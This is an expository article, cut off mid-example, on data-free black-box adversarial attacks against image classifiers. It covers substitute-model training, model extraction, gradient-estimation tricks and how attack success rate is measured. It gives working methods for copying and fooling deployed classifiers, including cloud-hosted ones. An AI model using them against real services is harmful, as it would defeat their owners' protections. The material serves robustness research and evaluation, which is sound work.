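# Attack success rate in data-free black-box attacks, and the choice between label and probability outputs

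## Substitute models and attacks without training data

In a data-free black-box attack, the attacker tries to fool an image classifier, the victim model, without seeing its internals or having its training images. The attacker can only query the victim, and uses its responses to synthetic images to train a second classifier, the substitute model, to imitate it. Small changes to an image that fool the substitute will often fool the victim too. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often they do. The field took shape in 2020 with work on small benchmark images, and it builds on findings about neural networks that go back to 2013.

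### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step called softmax turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat this output as a probability vector, whose i-th entry is the probability that the image belongs to class i. The label is the class with the largest entry, so it can be read off the vector, but the vector can't be recovered from it. For example, given a handwritten 3, a classifier might return 0.85 for "3", 0.10 for "8" and a total of 0.05 for the other digits. The label would be "3".

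In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's label for an image by adding a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one test, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". This was a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network outputs one chosen wrong class, whereas any wrong class counts as success in an untargeted attack.

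A change usually counts as "too faint to notice" if it stays within the perturbation bound ε, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, while the L2 norm measures the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use pixel values from 0 to 255, whereas Carlini and Wagner use values from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second. Carlini and Wagner also concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

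An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the model returns.

### Four attacks that follow the gradient

Four white-box attacks recur throughout this literature. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote as

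x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct class y. The method changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They argue that this works because networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts its output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

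The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes repeated small FGSM steps and clips the image to within ε of the original after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that runs a similar loop from random starting points inside the allowed region. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the wanted wrong class. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation, f falls to zero or below once the classifier gives that class, and the constant c balances the two terms.

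### From borrowed images to none

A black-box attacker has no access to the target's gradients but can rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples built on one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, by building examples on each of six models and testing them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest came from a pair of linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. When the two classifiers swapped roles, the error rate was 11.7%, but the perturbations were also smaller.

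Transfer rates vary so widely that an attacker who trains a model independently is relying partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) puts it. The attacker can improve the odds by training the model as a substitute that mimics the victim. The closer the substitute's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted label changes) is to the victim's, the more of its adversarial examples transfer.

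In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes for a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned only labels. They started with either 150 images from the MNIST test set or 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After training a substitute on these seed images and the victim's labels, they shifted each image a short step in a direction that changed the substitute's output, had the victim label the shifted copies, and trained again. Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 drawn digits into 6,400 inputs. The victim misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM adversarial examples (ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale) made with the MNIST-seeded substitute and 78.72% of those made with the trackpad-seeded one.

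This attack needs a small amount of real data, and later papers class it with methods that need such data. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, describes it as having access to part of the victim's original training data. That does not match the MetaMind experiment, where the seed images came from the test set or were drawn on a trackpad. Knockoff Nets, a 2019 method often compared with this attack, depends much more on real images.

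An attacker may be unable to collect even a small seed set. *Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) points to tasks such as recognising people, where privacy law tightly controls the relevant images. Papernot and colleagues tried sending the victim Gaussian noise instead, but their substitutes failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the victim was built for.

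*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to train a substitute model for adversarial attacks without any real images, and Wang and colleagues credit it as the first. Research on knowledge distillation, which copies one network's behaviour into another, was already using synthetic images.

### The pipeline, step by step

The attack starts with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. DaST takes its generator from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a design in which two networks train against each other. An ordinary GAN learns from real images, but without them a generator may produce images that fall into only a few of the victim's classes, and the substitute then learns nothing about the rest. To cover all the classes, Zhou and colleagues gave the generator a separate branch for each class, with a shared final stage, and penalized images that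 were not classified as their branch's class. Wang and colleagues fed a learned code for the class into each image-building layer of the generator and added a loss term that pushes images of different classes apart.

The attacker sends the synthetic images to the victim and records the responses. For each training query, the victim returns only its top class in the label-based setting and a probability for every class in the probability-based setting.

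Next, the substitute trains on the pairs of images and responses until its outputs are close to the victim's. The loss function depends on whether the victim returns labels or probabilities. The substitute alternates training with the generator, which learns to produce images on which the substitute and victim still differ. Zhou and colleagues reason that if the substitute matched the victim on every possible input, the attack would be as strong as a white-box attack, but they acknowledge that no finite amount of training can achieve this.

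To learn which images will expose disagreement between the substitute and the victim, the generator needs gradients that pass through the victim, but *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that a black box does not provide them. DaST uses the substitute in place of the victim for the class penalty, on the reasoning that the two become more alike during training. MAZE, a 2021 method that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places early in this line of work, estimates the missing gradient from the victim's outputs. Some later methods train several substitutes and steer the generator toward images on which they disagree.

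The generator is no longer needed once training ends. The attacker has access to all of the substitute's gradients, so they run FGSM, BIM, PGD or C&W on the substitute with ordinary images and submit the results to the victim. Zhou and colleagues took their starting images from the 10,000-image test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The ASR is the share of adversarial examples that succeed, and its definition includes which test images can be counted.

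The first three steps are also an attack by themselves, called model extraction, which aims only to produce a working copy of the victim model. Much of the recent work on data-free training comes from research on model extraction and reports the copy's accuracy, sometimes along with an ASR.

Some newer versions no longer train the generator against the substitute. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) buy their images from an online diffusion model, which produces pictures from text by removing noise in stages. They send prompts such as "a photo of a church", pre-train the substitute on the resulting pictures, and then submit a subset to the victim, one query per picture, to collect labels for fine-tuning. They generate adversarial examples by running FGSM, BIM and PGD on the finished substitute, much as in 2020.

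### What "data-free" covers

"Data-free" describes only how the substitute is trained. *DiMEx* (2026) gives a strict version, in which the attacker has neither the victim's training data nor other images from the same distribution. Evaluating the attack still requires real images, because an adversarial example is an altered version of a clean image. It also requires the correct labels of those images, to tell whether the victim has misclassified the altered versions.

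Real data may also influence DaST's training indirectly. The pseudocode ties the length of training to the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate, but Zhou and colleagues do not specify which data they used to compute them. If they used the test set, as they did for their published figures, then real images helped decide when to stop training.

Attacks that use diffusion models are data-free in an even looser sense. Wang and colleagues start their generator from random weights, so it learns about the task only through the victim. A diffusion model has already been trained on real photographs. Before sending the victim any queries, the substitute of Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the diffusion model and its class-name prompts.

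In *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, with class names and got drawings and landscapes mixed in with the photographs they wanted. For some classes, the victim recognised fewer than 10% of the pictures as the class in the prompt. In the label-based setting, they kept the pictures whose label didn't change when a little noise was added, treated those as close to the victim's training data, and had Stable Diffusion generate variations on them. The literature counts all of this as data-free because the attacker collects no images.

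### Queries in training and queries per image

Many black-box attacks don't use a substitute. Mahmood and Rathbun classify these by what the victim returns. Score-based attacks need the probabilities or logits, while decision-based attacks need only the label. Both kinds repeatedly alter the image under attack and send it to the victim, using each response to choose the next change, and they start over for each new image. A substitute attack queries the victim while training the substitute. After that, the attacker can build new adversarial examples without querying the victim again.

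Zhou and colleagues compared substitute and query-based attacks on a digit classifier they had deployed on Microsoft Azure. Boundary, a decision-based attack, succeeded on every image, averaging about 671 queries each. A score-based attack using greedy local search needed about 297 queries per image and succeeded 40.51% of the time. Label-based DaST with BIM used 20 million queries in training, then succeeded 98.35% of the time without further queries. At Boundary's rate, 20 million queries would be enough to attack roughly 30,000 images, three times the size of the MNIST test set. The substitute therefore saves queries only for an attacker with a great many images to alter.

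Zhou and colleagues also argue that their attack is harder to detect. Their training queries all differ, whereas a per-image attack sends long runs of near-identical pictures that a defender could spot. This is plausible, but a large number of queries is also a warning sign, and Papernot and colleagues kept their query count low partly for that reason.

One of the main things attacks have since competed on is the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send while training the substitute. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) compares label-based extraction attacks, including two data-free ones that used 8 million queries, 160 times the size of the victim's training set. Its own attack used 45,000 queries and trailed those two by 6 to 9.5%. *DiMEx* assumes a budget typically below 100,000, and Shi and colleagues allowed 150,000 when they compared attack success rates.

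## How attack success rate is calculated

Zhou and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as n/m, where m is the number of adversarial examples the attacker makes and n is the number that fool the victim model. The rate depends on which images the attacker may start from and what counts as fooling the model, both of which differ between untargeted and targeted attacks.

### Which images are eligible

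Let V(x) be the label that the victim gives to an image x. Each test image xᵢ has a correct class yᵢ, and the attacker turns it into an adversarial example xᵢ′ that stays within the perturbation bound. For untargeted attacks, Zhou and colleagues start only from images that the victim classifies correctly, so

Untargeted ASR = #{V(xᵢ) = yᵢ and V(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / #{V(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

where # means the number of test images that meet the condition in braces. For targeted attacks, each image also has a chosen wrong class tᵢ. Here they start only from images that the victim does not already assign to that class:

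Targeted ASR = #{V(xᵢ) ≠ tᵢ and V(xᵢ′) = tᵢ} / #{V(xᵢ) ≠ tᵢ}

The denominator counts only the eligible images. Without this filter, the victim's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. The digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues attacked on Microsoft Azure was only 91.93% accurate on MNIST, so an attacker who submitted the test images unchanged would have a success rate of about 8%. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), who compare 60 detectors of manipulated faces in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, filter their images for the same reason. They want to separate the failures an attack causes from the errors each detector makes anyway.

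More images are eligible for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. Images that the victim classifies correctly are eligible for both. Images that it misclassifies are eligible only for a targeted attack, provided the victim's answer isn't already the chosen wrong class. For example, if the victim mistakes a handwritten 3 for a 5 and the attack changes that answer to the intended 8, the attack counts as a success.

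The formula also does not specify how to choose tᵢ. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between large photograph classifiers and picked each target by hand so that its meaning was far from the correct class. Targeting a similar class, such as "truck" for a picture of a car, is probably easier.

Later papers on data-free attacks repeat both rules. Wang and colleagues adopted them in 2021 for their method, DDG+AST, citing DaST as the source, and Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022) used them again in *DST*, a follow-up with the same first author. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, restate the n/m fraction and both filters almost word for word, as do Shi and colleagues (2025). Shi and colleagues start untargeted attacks from images that "the model" classifies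 correctly and don't specify whether this is the victim or the substitute, though they presumably mean the victim.

One ambiguity remains in m, the number of adversarial examples. FGSM, BIM and PGD always return an altered image, whether or not it fools the substitute, so m equals the number of eligible images. C&W searches for a perturbation that works on the substitute and can end without finding one, so the attack success rate depends on whether m includes those failures. Zhou and colleagues left C&W out of their Azure results because they found it hard to generate examples with it.

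### Only the victim's top class matters

Scoring an adversarial example requires only the victim model's predicted label. Suppose the victim gives a clean image of a 3 a probability of 0.85 for "3". If the adversarial version lowers this to 0.41 and raises "8" to 0.39, the attack has failed because "3" is still the most likely label. If the victim instead gives "8" 0.41 and "3" 0.39, the attack has succeeded, and it counts the same as one that raises "8" to 0.99.

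The calculation is the same whichever output the attacker used in training, because scoring uses only the top-ranked class. "Label-based" and "probability-based" describe how the attacker trained the substitute, so an ASR of 60% means the same thing in both settings. Zhang and colleagues accordingly give a single scoring rule for their label-only and probability-only experiments. In SecML-Torch, a Python library for testing classifiers against attacks, *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* also compares predicted labels with correct ones and takes no probabilities as input.

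*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a finer measure, the interest class rank. It records how far the correct class has fallen in the victim's ranking after an untargeted attack, or how high the chosen class has climbed after a targeted one. This would distinguish an attack that nearly succeeded from one that had no effect, but it requires the victim's full ranking of classes, which a victim that returns only labels does not provide.

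In a two-class problem, the label may depend on a threshold as well as on the probabilities. Each detector in the study by Mamede and colleagues outputs the probability that a face is fake, and labels the face fake if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy on separate validation images. Moving it would change the ASR even if every probability stayed the same. Untargeted and targeted attacks also have the same goal in a two-class problem, because there is only one wrong label.

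### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 test images and the victim classifies 900 of them correctly. The attacker makes an untargeted adversarial example from each of the 900. Of these, 800 fool the substitute, and 500 of the 800 also fool the victim. Of the 100 that do not fool the substitute, 20 fool the victim. The victim misclassifies 520 of the 900 adversarial examples in total, so the ASR is 57.8%.

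The ASR includes the 20 accidental successes and ignores what happened on the substitute. Shi and colleagues also define a conditional transfer rate, which is the probability that an adversarial example fools the victim given that it has fooled the substitute. If S(x) is the substitute's label for x, then

T = P( V(x′) ≠ y | S(x′) ≠ y )

In the example, T is 500/800, or 62.5%. The two measures are related by

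ASR = s·T + (1 − s)·r

where s is the share of adversarial examples that fool the substitute (800/900) and r is the share of the remainder that fool the victim (20/100). A low ASR can therefore come from poor transfer or from an attack that seldom works even on the substitute.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | (500 + 20) / 900 | 57.8% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
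| Share of eligible images that fool both models | 500 / 900 | 55.6% |
| Victim's error rate over all images | (500 + 20 + 100) / 1,000 | 62.0% |

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the conditional rate because it isolates transfer. The joint probability of fooling both models, the alternative it considers, also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the first model, so it does not allow a fair comparison of transfer across settings.

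The conditional rate has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when the attack rarely fools the victim. If only 80 of the 900 adversarial examples fooled the substitute and 72 of those also fooled the victim, T would be 90%. If none of the other 820 fooled the victim, the ASR would be 8%. The ASR is the better measure of how many of a given set of images an attacker can get past the victim.

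An attacker may still care about T, because they can test every adversarial example on their own substitute without querying the target, then submit only the ones that fool the substitute. In the worked example, the attacker would submit 800 images instead of 900 and succeed with 62.5% of them, but would lose the 20 successes among the other 100. Shi and colleagues take 1/T as the expected number of queries per success, which would be 1.6 here. This assumes that each submission has the same independent chance of working, and it leaves out the queries used to train the substitute.

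The names of these measures don't reliably show which one a paper has used. Gu and colleagues call the conditional rate the "fooling rate" and describe it as the most popular measure of transferability, but their glossary defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, with no condition on the other model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) avoids the problem by reporting both kinds of figure. It gives the victim's overall error and targeted success, then untargeted and targeted transfer rates that include only examples that succeeded on the first model.

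The last row of the table drops the eligibility filter. If the 100 images that the victim originally got wrong stay wrong after the attack, the victim misclassifies 620 of 1,000, or 62%. A perturbation can occasionally correct a wrong answer, which would lower the figure. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) uses a measure of this kind, the "success score", which divides the number of adversarial examples that fool the target system by the total number of samples. SecML-Torch does the same by default. Its untargeted success rate is 1 minus the victim's accuracy on whatever images the user supplies, so anyone who wants ASR as DaST defines it has to remove the ineligible images first.

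The gap between 57.8% and 62% is small because the victim in the example is 90% accurate, and it widens for less accurate victims. One of the victims that Shi and colleagues used for model extraction correctly classified only 53.14% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At the same ASR of 57.8%, its error rate over all images would be about 78%, including the 47% of images it misclassified before any attack.

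Liu and colleagues selected images more strictly than DaST. They used 100 images that all five of their classifiers got right, reasoning that transfer between two models means little when the models can't classify the original image. This excludes mistakes that the attacked model, or the model used to build the examples, already makes on the original images. The remaining images may be unusually easy to classify, which could make them harder to attack. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of adversarial examples that the attacked model still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Their figure of 17% for examples built on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, corresponds to an ASR of 83%.

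ASR can also be calculated by allowing the attacker several tries at each image. Mamede and colleagues built adversarial examples on each of their 60 detectors and tested them on the others. Averaged over the detectors used to build the examples, the mean ASR was 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and 19.52% for a version of C&W. They then counted an image as a success if any example made from it, by either attack, fooled the victim. The mean rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded detectors that shared the victim's architecture or had trained on all of its manipulated images. They treat this as an upper bound on the victim's vulnerability. A real attacker would reach it only by submitting versions until one worked, or by knowing in advance which version to send.

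### Noise, chance and the victim's own weakness

An ASR of 57.8% does not show how much of the success is due to the substitute, because some images lie so close to the victim's decision boundary that almost any change of size ε would alter their label. Adding random noise of the same size to the same eligible images and counting the errors shows how many. For FGSM, which moves every pixel by ε, a fair comparison adds or subtracts ε at random for each pixel. The random change then has the same L∞ and L2 norms as the adversarial one and differs only in direction.

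In the worked example, if noise fooled the victim on 27 of the 900 images (3%), nearly all of the 57.8% would be due to the attack. If it fooled the victim on 270 (30%), about half of the successes might have happened without any substitute. When Liu and colleagues tested Gaussian noise for comparison, it never moved an image into its target class, so even a modest targeted success rate is hard to attribute to random disturbance.

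A targeted attack can succeed by chance. If a perturbation causes errors without steering the victim model toward the target class, and those errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, 1/(K − 1) of them will fall in the target class, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, that is 11.1% of the errors. The expected targeted success rate is therefore 11.1% if the model misclassifies every image, but only about 1.5% if it misclassifies 14% of them.

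In label-based experiments on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested substitutes trained on the victim's own training images, and the targeted ASR against three victims was 9.92%, 10.24% and 9.09%. These scores are close to the one-in-ten rate of random guessing, but they suggest that the attacks did steer the victims. The same substitutes had untargeted scores of only 10% to 14%, so errors not steered toward the chosen class should have landed there in less than 2% of cases.

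This reading assumes that errors spread evenly across the classes, which may not be true. A classifier under attack may favour one or two classes, and if the target class is one of them, the success rate will be high even if the attack doesn't steer inputs towards it. An evaluator could check this by counting how often adversarial examples aimed at one class land in each of the others, but the published tables don't include these counts.

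A targeted score can be higher than an untargeted one, even though the goal is harder. Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with a substitute trained on the victim's own training set. Using C&W on CIFAR-10, this substitute scored 23.15% in the targeted test and 9.76% in the untargeted one, probably because the average perturbation was larger in the targeted test (2.05 versus 0.77). The two scores do not show which goal was easier unless the perturbations are similar in size.

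A high ASR can also mean that the victim is easy to attack. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues that a measure of transferability should indicate how useful a model is for attacking a victim, regardless of the victim's robustness. It treats ASR as a curve that rises with perturbation size, not as a single number at one ε. A simpler approach is to compare the ASR with that of a white-box attack on the victim at the same ε. If the white-box attack succeeds on 99% of eligible images, a substitute with an ASR of 57.8% is well short of what is possible, but if it succeeds on only 60%, the same substitute is almost as good as the victim's own gradients.

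Gu and colleagues describe a measure from a 2021 paper by Liang and colleagues that uses the same comparison. It takes the change in the victim's output caused by a perturbation made on the substitute, and divides it by the change caused by a perturbation made on the victim itself. An attacker can't calculate this ratio because it requires the victim's gradients. Researchers can calculate it when they trained the victim themselves, as they did in most experiments in this literature, though not in those on Azure.

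### Sampling error and variation between training runs

The ASR is a proportion estimated from a limited number of images, so another set of test images would give a slightly different result. If the eligible images are a random sample, the usual approximate 95% interval is

ASR ± 1.96 · √( ASR · (1 − ASR) / m )

In the worked example, the ASR is 0.578 and m is 900, so the margin is about ±3.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 54.6% to 61.0%. With 10,000 eligible images, the margin would be about ±1 point. With the 100 images that Liu and colleagues used, an ASR of 83% has a margin of more than 7 points.

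The formula for the margin is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues report that all of their BIM examples fooled an Azure digit classifier, so the formula gives a margin of zero. By a common rule of thumb, if m trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m, which is 3% for 100 images and 0.03% for 10,000.

Some published differences are smaller than a margin of ±1 point. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues count untargeted FGSM and BIM among the cases in which probability-based DaST beats the substitute trained on the victim's own training set. DaST scores 39.63% against 39.10% for FGSM and 59.71% against 59.18% for BIM, a lead of 0.53 points in both cases. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each score has a margin of at least about one point. A paired test might still detect so small a lead, because both substitutes are used to attack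 the same images. It would compare the number of images on which only DaST succeeds with the number on which only the other substitute does, so it needs results for each image as well as the two percentages.

Besides the sampling error from the choice of test images, ASR varies because of training. The substitute and generator start from random weights, and the generator's input is also random, so repeating the whole attack with the same settings will produce a different substitute and a different ASR. Reducing both kinds of variation takes more test images and averaging over more training runs, because each reduces only one of them.

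Papers differ in how many times they repeat their experiments. Zhou and colleagues give a single figure for each test. Wang and colleagues (2021) average five repeats for DDG+AST, Wang and colleagues (2022) average ten for DST, and Shi and colleagues average over three random seeds. None of the last three papers reports the spread of its repeats, so readers can't judge whether a lead is larger than the variation between runs. The DDG+AST and DST papers both describe repeating each "testing", which could mean that they trained several substitutes or that they attacked the victim repeatedly with one substitute. In the second case, the average would not cover variation in training.

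The precision of an average ASR depends heavily on the number of training runs. If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 95% interval for the average, calculated from the runs themselves, would typically be about ±7.5 points with three runs, ±3.7 with five and ±2.1 with ten. Under these conditions, three runs are enough to establish a lead of 15 points but not a lead of 3.

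The ASR can also change a lot within a single run. When Zhang and colleagues retrained DaST, its ASR fluctuated sharply while gradually declining. Shi and colleagues saved their CIFAR-10 substitute every five epochs (passes through the training data) while pre-training it on synthetic pictures. The ASR rose quickly over the first five epochs and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, so they recommend stopping early. This is sensible for an attacker, but a researcher who picks the version with the highest ASR on the test images and reports that same ASR will overstate it on average, because that version was the best partly by luck. Choosing the version on one set of images and measuring its ASR on another would remove this bias.

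Mamede and colleagues give a fuller account of uncertainty, though for a different question. They tested whether adversarial examples transfer better between detectors that have something in common, and found, for example, that sharing an exact architecture raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22.34 points. Their 3,540 pairs come from only 60 detectors, so the pairs are not independent. They therefore removed each detector in turn, both as a model for building examples and as a victim, recalculated the result, and based their 95% intervals on how much the result changed. They also adjusted the p-values to limit the risk of a false positive across their 19 significance tests. Their intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of detectors, which a larger test set or more random seeds would not address.

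## What a substitute learns from labels and from probabilities

Suppose a victim model with three classes assigns the probabilities (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) to synthetic image A and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to synthetic image B. In the label-based setting, the attacker sees only class 1 for both images. In the probability-based setting, the attacker also sees that class 2 was a close second for A and that no other class was close for B. This helps the attacker build adversarial examples because it suggests which images lie near a decision boundary and which class is on the other side.

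### The information in each response

Researchers often call the extra detail in probability outputs "dark knowledge". If a victim gives a picture of a cat 0.30 for "dog" and 0.001 for "truck", the attacker learns something from a single query about how the victim separates all three classes. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence for services that return scores, describes training on full score vectors as far more sample-efficient than training on labels. *ADS-C* (2026), another defence paper, cites a knowledge distillation experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which destroying the structure among the non-target classes removed most of the benefit of distillation.

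With ten classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A probability vector has nine independent entries, and each may have several informative digits.

An attacker can also learn more about the victim's logits from probabilities than from labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels therefore can't distinguish two victims that have the same decision boundaries but different confidence. Probabilities reveal the difference between any two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Class 1's logit exceeds class 2's by ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.32 for image A and by ln(0.98/0.01) = 4.58 for image B. Only the amount added to every logit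 remains unknown.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, estimate that amount for their method, DFME, by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms. This gives logits of (0.91, 0.59, −1.49) for A and (3.06, −1.53, −1.53) for B. The method assumes that the victim's true logits average about zero, which held for the three architectures they checked. The mean error was at most 0.00002, compared with about 4 to 5 for the raw logarithms.

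A label reveals less per query than a set of probabilities, but an attacker can combine many labels. If two images have different labels, the attacker can query the image halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. After ten queries, the attacker has located a boundary crossing to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

Cryptographers have recovered the parameters of some networks from labels alone. Work presented at Eurocrypt 2025 showed how to do this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this does not always hold. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. A substitute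 only has to imitate the victim's behaviour, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) concludes that labels can still be enough for that if the attacker has a larger query budget.

### Training losses

Let S be the substitute's probability vector and V the victim's. In the label-based setting, the usual loss for training the substitute is cross-entropy:

L = −ln S_y

where y is the victim's label. In the probability-based setting, one common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

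L = Σᵢ Vᵢ ln(Vᵢ / Sᵢ)

Another loss for probabilities is a norm of the difference between the two vectors, such as the Euclidean distance. Zhou and colleagues use cross-entropy for labels and a norm for probabilities in *DaST*, and Zhang and colleagues do the same. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) uses KL divergence.

Suppose the substitute currently outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for both images. With cross-entropy or KL divergence as the loss, a training step pushes the substitute's logits in the direction V − S, where V is the victim's output and S is the substitute's. If the victim returns only a label, V is the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0).

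| Victim's response | Loss | Push on the substitute's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Label for A or B: class 1 | 0.51 (cross-entropy) | (+0.40, −0.30, −0.10) |
| Probabilities for A: (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | 0.03 (KL) | (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05) |
| Probabilities for B: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.42 (KL) | (+0.38, −0.29, −0.09) |

For image B, the two settings have almost the same effect. For image A, the substitute already gives class 1 more probability than the victim does, so training on probabilities lowers that probability slightly, while training on the label raises it. KL divergence reaches zero once the substitute matches the victim, but cross-entropy on a label keeps falling until the substitute gives class 1 a probability of 1, which encourages overconfidence on ambiguous images. Labels from nearby images on the other side of the boundary can correct this, but only if the attacker queries those images.

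Cross-entropy on a label is the same as KL divergence from a one-hot vector, because every term with Vᵢ = 0 disappears. An attacker can therefore use KL divergence in both settings. Wang and colleagues did this when they developed DST, and compared it with mean squared error. They used PGD to attack an AlexNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. The untargeted success rates were:

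| Training loss | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 30.82% | 15.33% | 12.40% | 7.54% |
| KL divergence | 48.99% | 23.47% | 21.36% | 14.22% |
| KL divergence plus distances between outputs | 59.32% | 29.65% | 24.81% | 20.23% |

Replacing mean squared error with KL divergence multiplied the success rate by 1.5 to 1.9 in both settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that KL divergence makes the two models' outputs more alike, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that squared error corrects confident mistakes only weakly. Suppose the label is class 1 and the substitute outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The gradient on the class 1 logit has a magnitude of 0.99 with cross-entropy, but only about 0.04 with squared error summed over the classes, because the softmax is nearly flat when the substitute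 is so confident.

Truong and colleagues found that KL divergence produced a less accurate substitute than the ℓ1 loss, which sums the absolute differences between the two models' logits. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the substitute's accuracy was 76.7% with KL divergence and 88.1% with the ℓ1 loss. With 2 million queries on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the accuracies were 84.7% and 95.2%. These results don't contradict DST's, because neither paper compared all three losses and DST measured attack success instead of accuracy.

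Truong and colleagues attribute the advantage of the ℓ1 loss to its effect on the generator. As the substitute approaches the victim, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the image shrinks towards zero, so the generator gets little guidance about which images to produce next. The gradient of the ℓ1 loss shrinks less because it depends on the sign of each logit difference, not its size. Their measurements support this explanation, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it without further assumptions. The ℓ1 loss also depends on good estimates of the logits. When they used logarithms without subtracting the average, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%. An attacker who sees only labels can't estimate the victim's logits this way.

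### Estimating the victim's gradients

The attacker can train the substitute without the victim's gradients, because changing the substitute's weights doesn't affect the victim's responses. Changing the generator's weights, however, changes the images and therefore the responses of both models, and with them the disagreement L. If θ stands for the generator's weights and x for an image it produces, the chain rule gives

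∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

The attacker owns the generator and can compute ∂x/∂θ exactly. The other factor, ∂L/∂x, depends on the inside of the victim, so Kariyappa and colleagues estimate it with a method called forward differences. They query the victim with x, move the image a small distance ε in a random direction u, and query again. The estimate is

g = d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u

where d is the number of values in the image and u has length 1. Averaging over m random directions makes the estimate more accurate. Estimating the gradient for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, is much cheaper than doing so for a generator with millions of weights. DFME uses the same method, and both papers set ε to 0.001.

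For example, suppose a small step of 0.01 lowers the victim's probability for class 1 from 0.60 to 0.58. The slope in that direction is

(0.58 − 0.60) / 0.01 = −2

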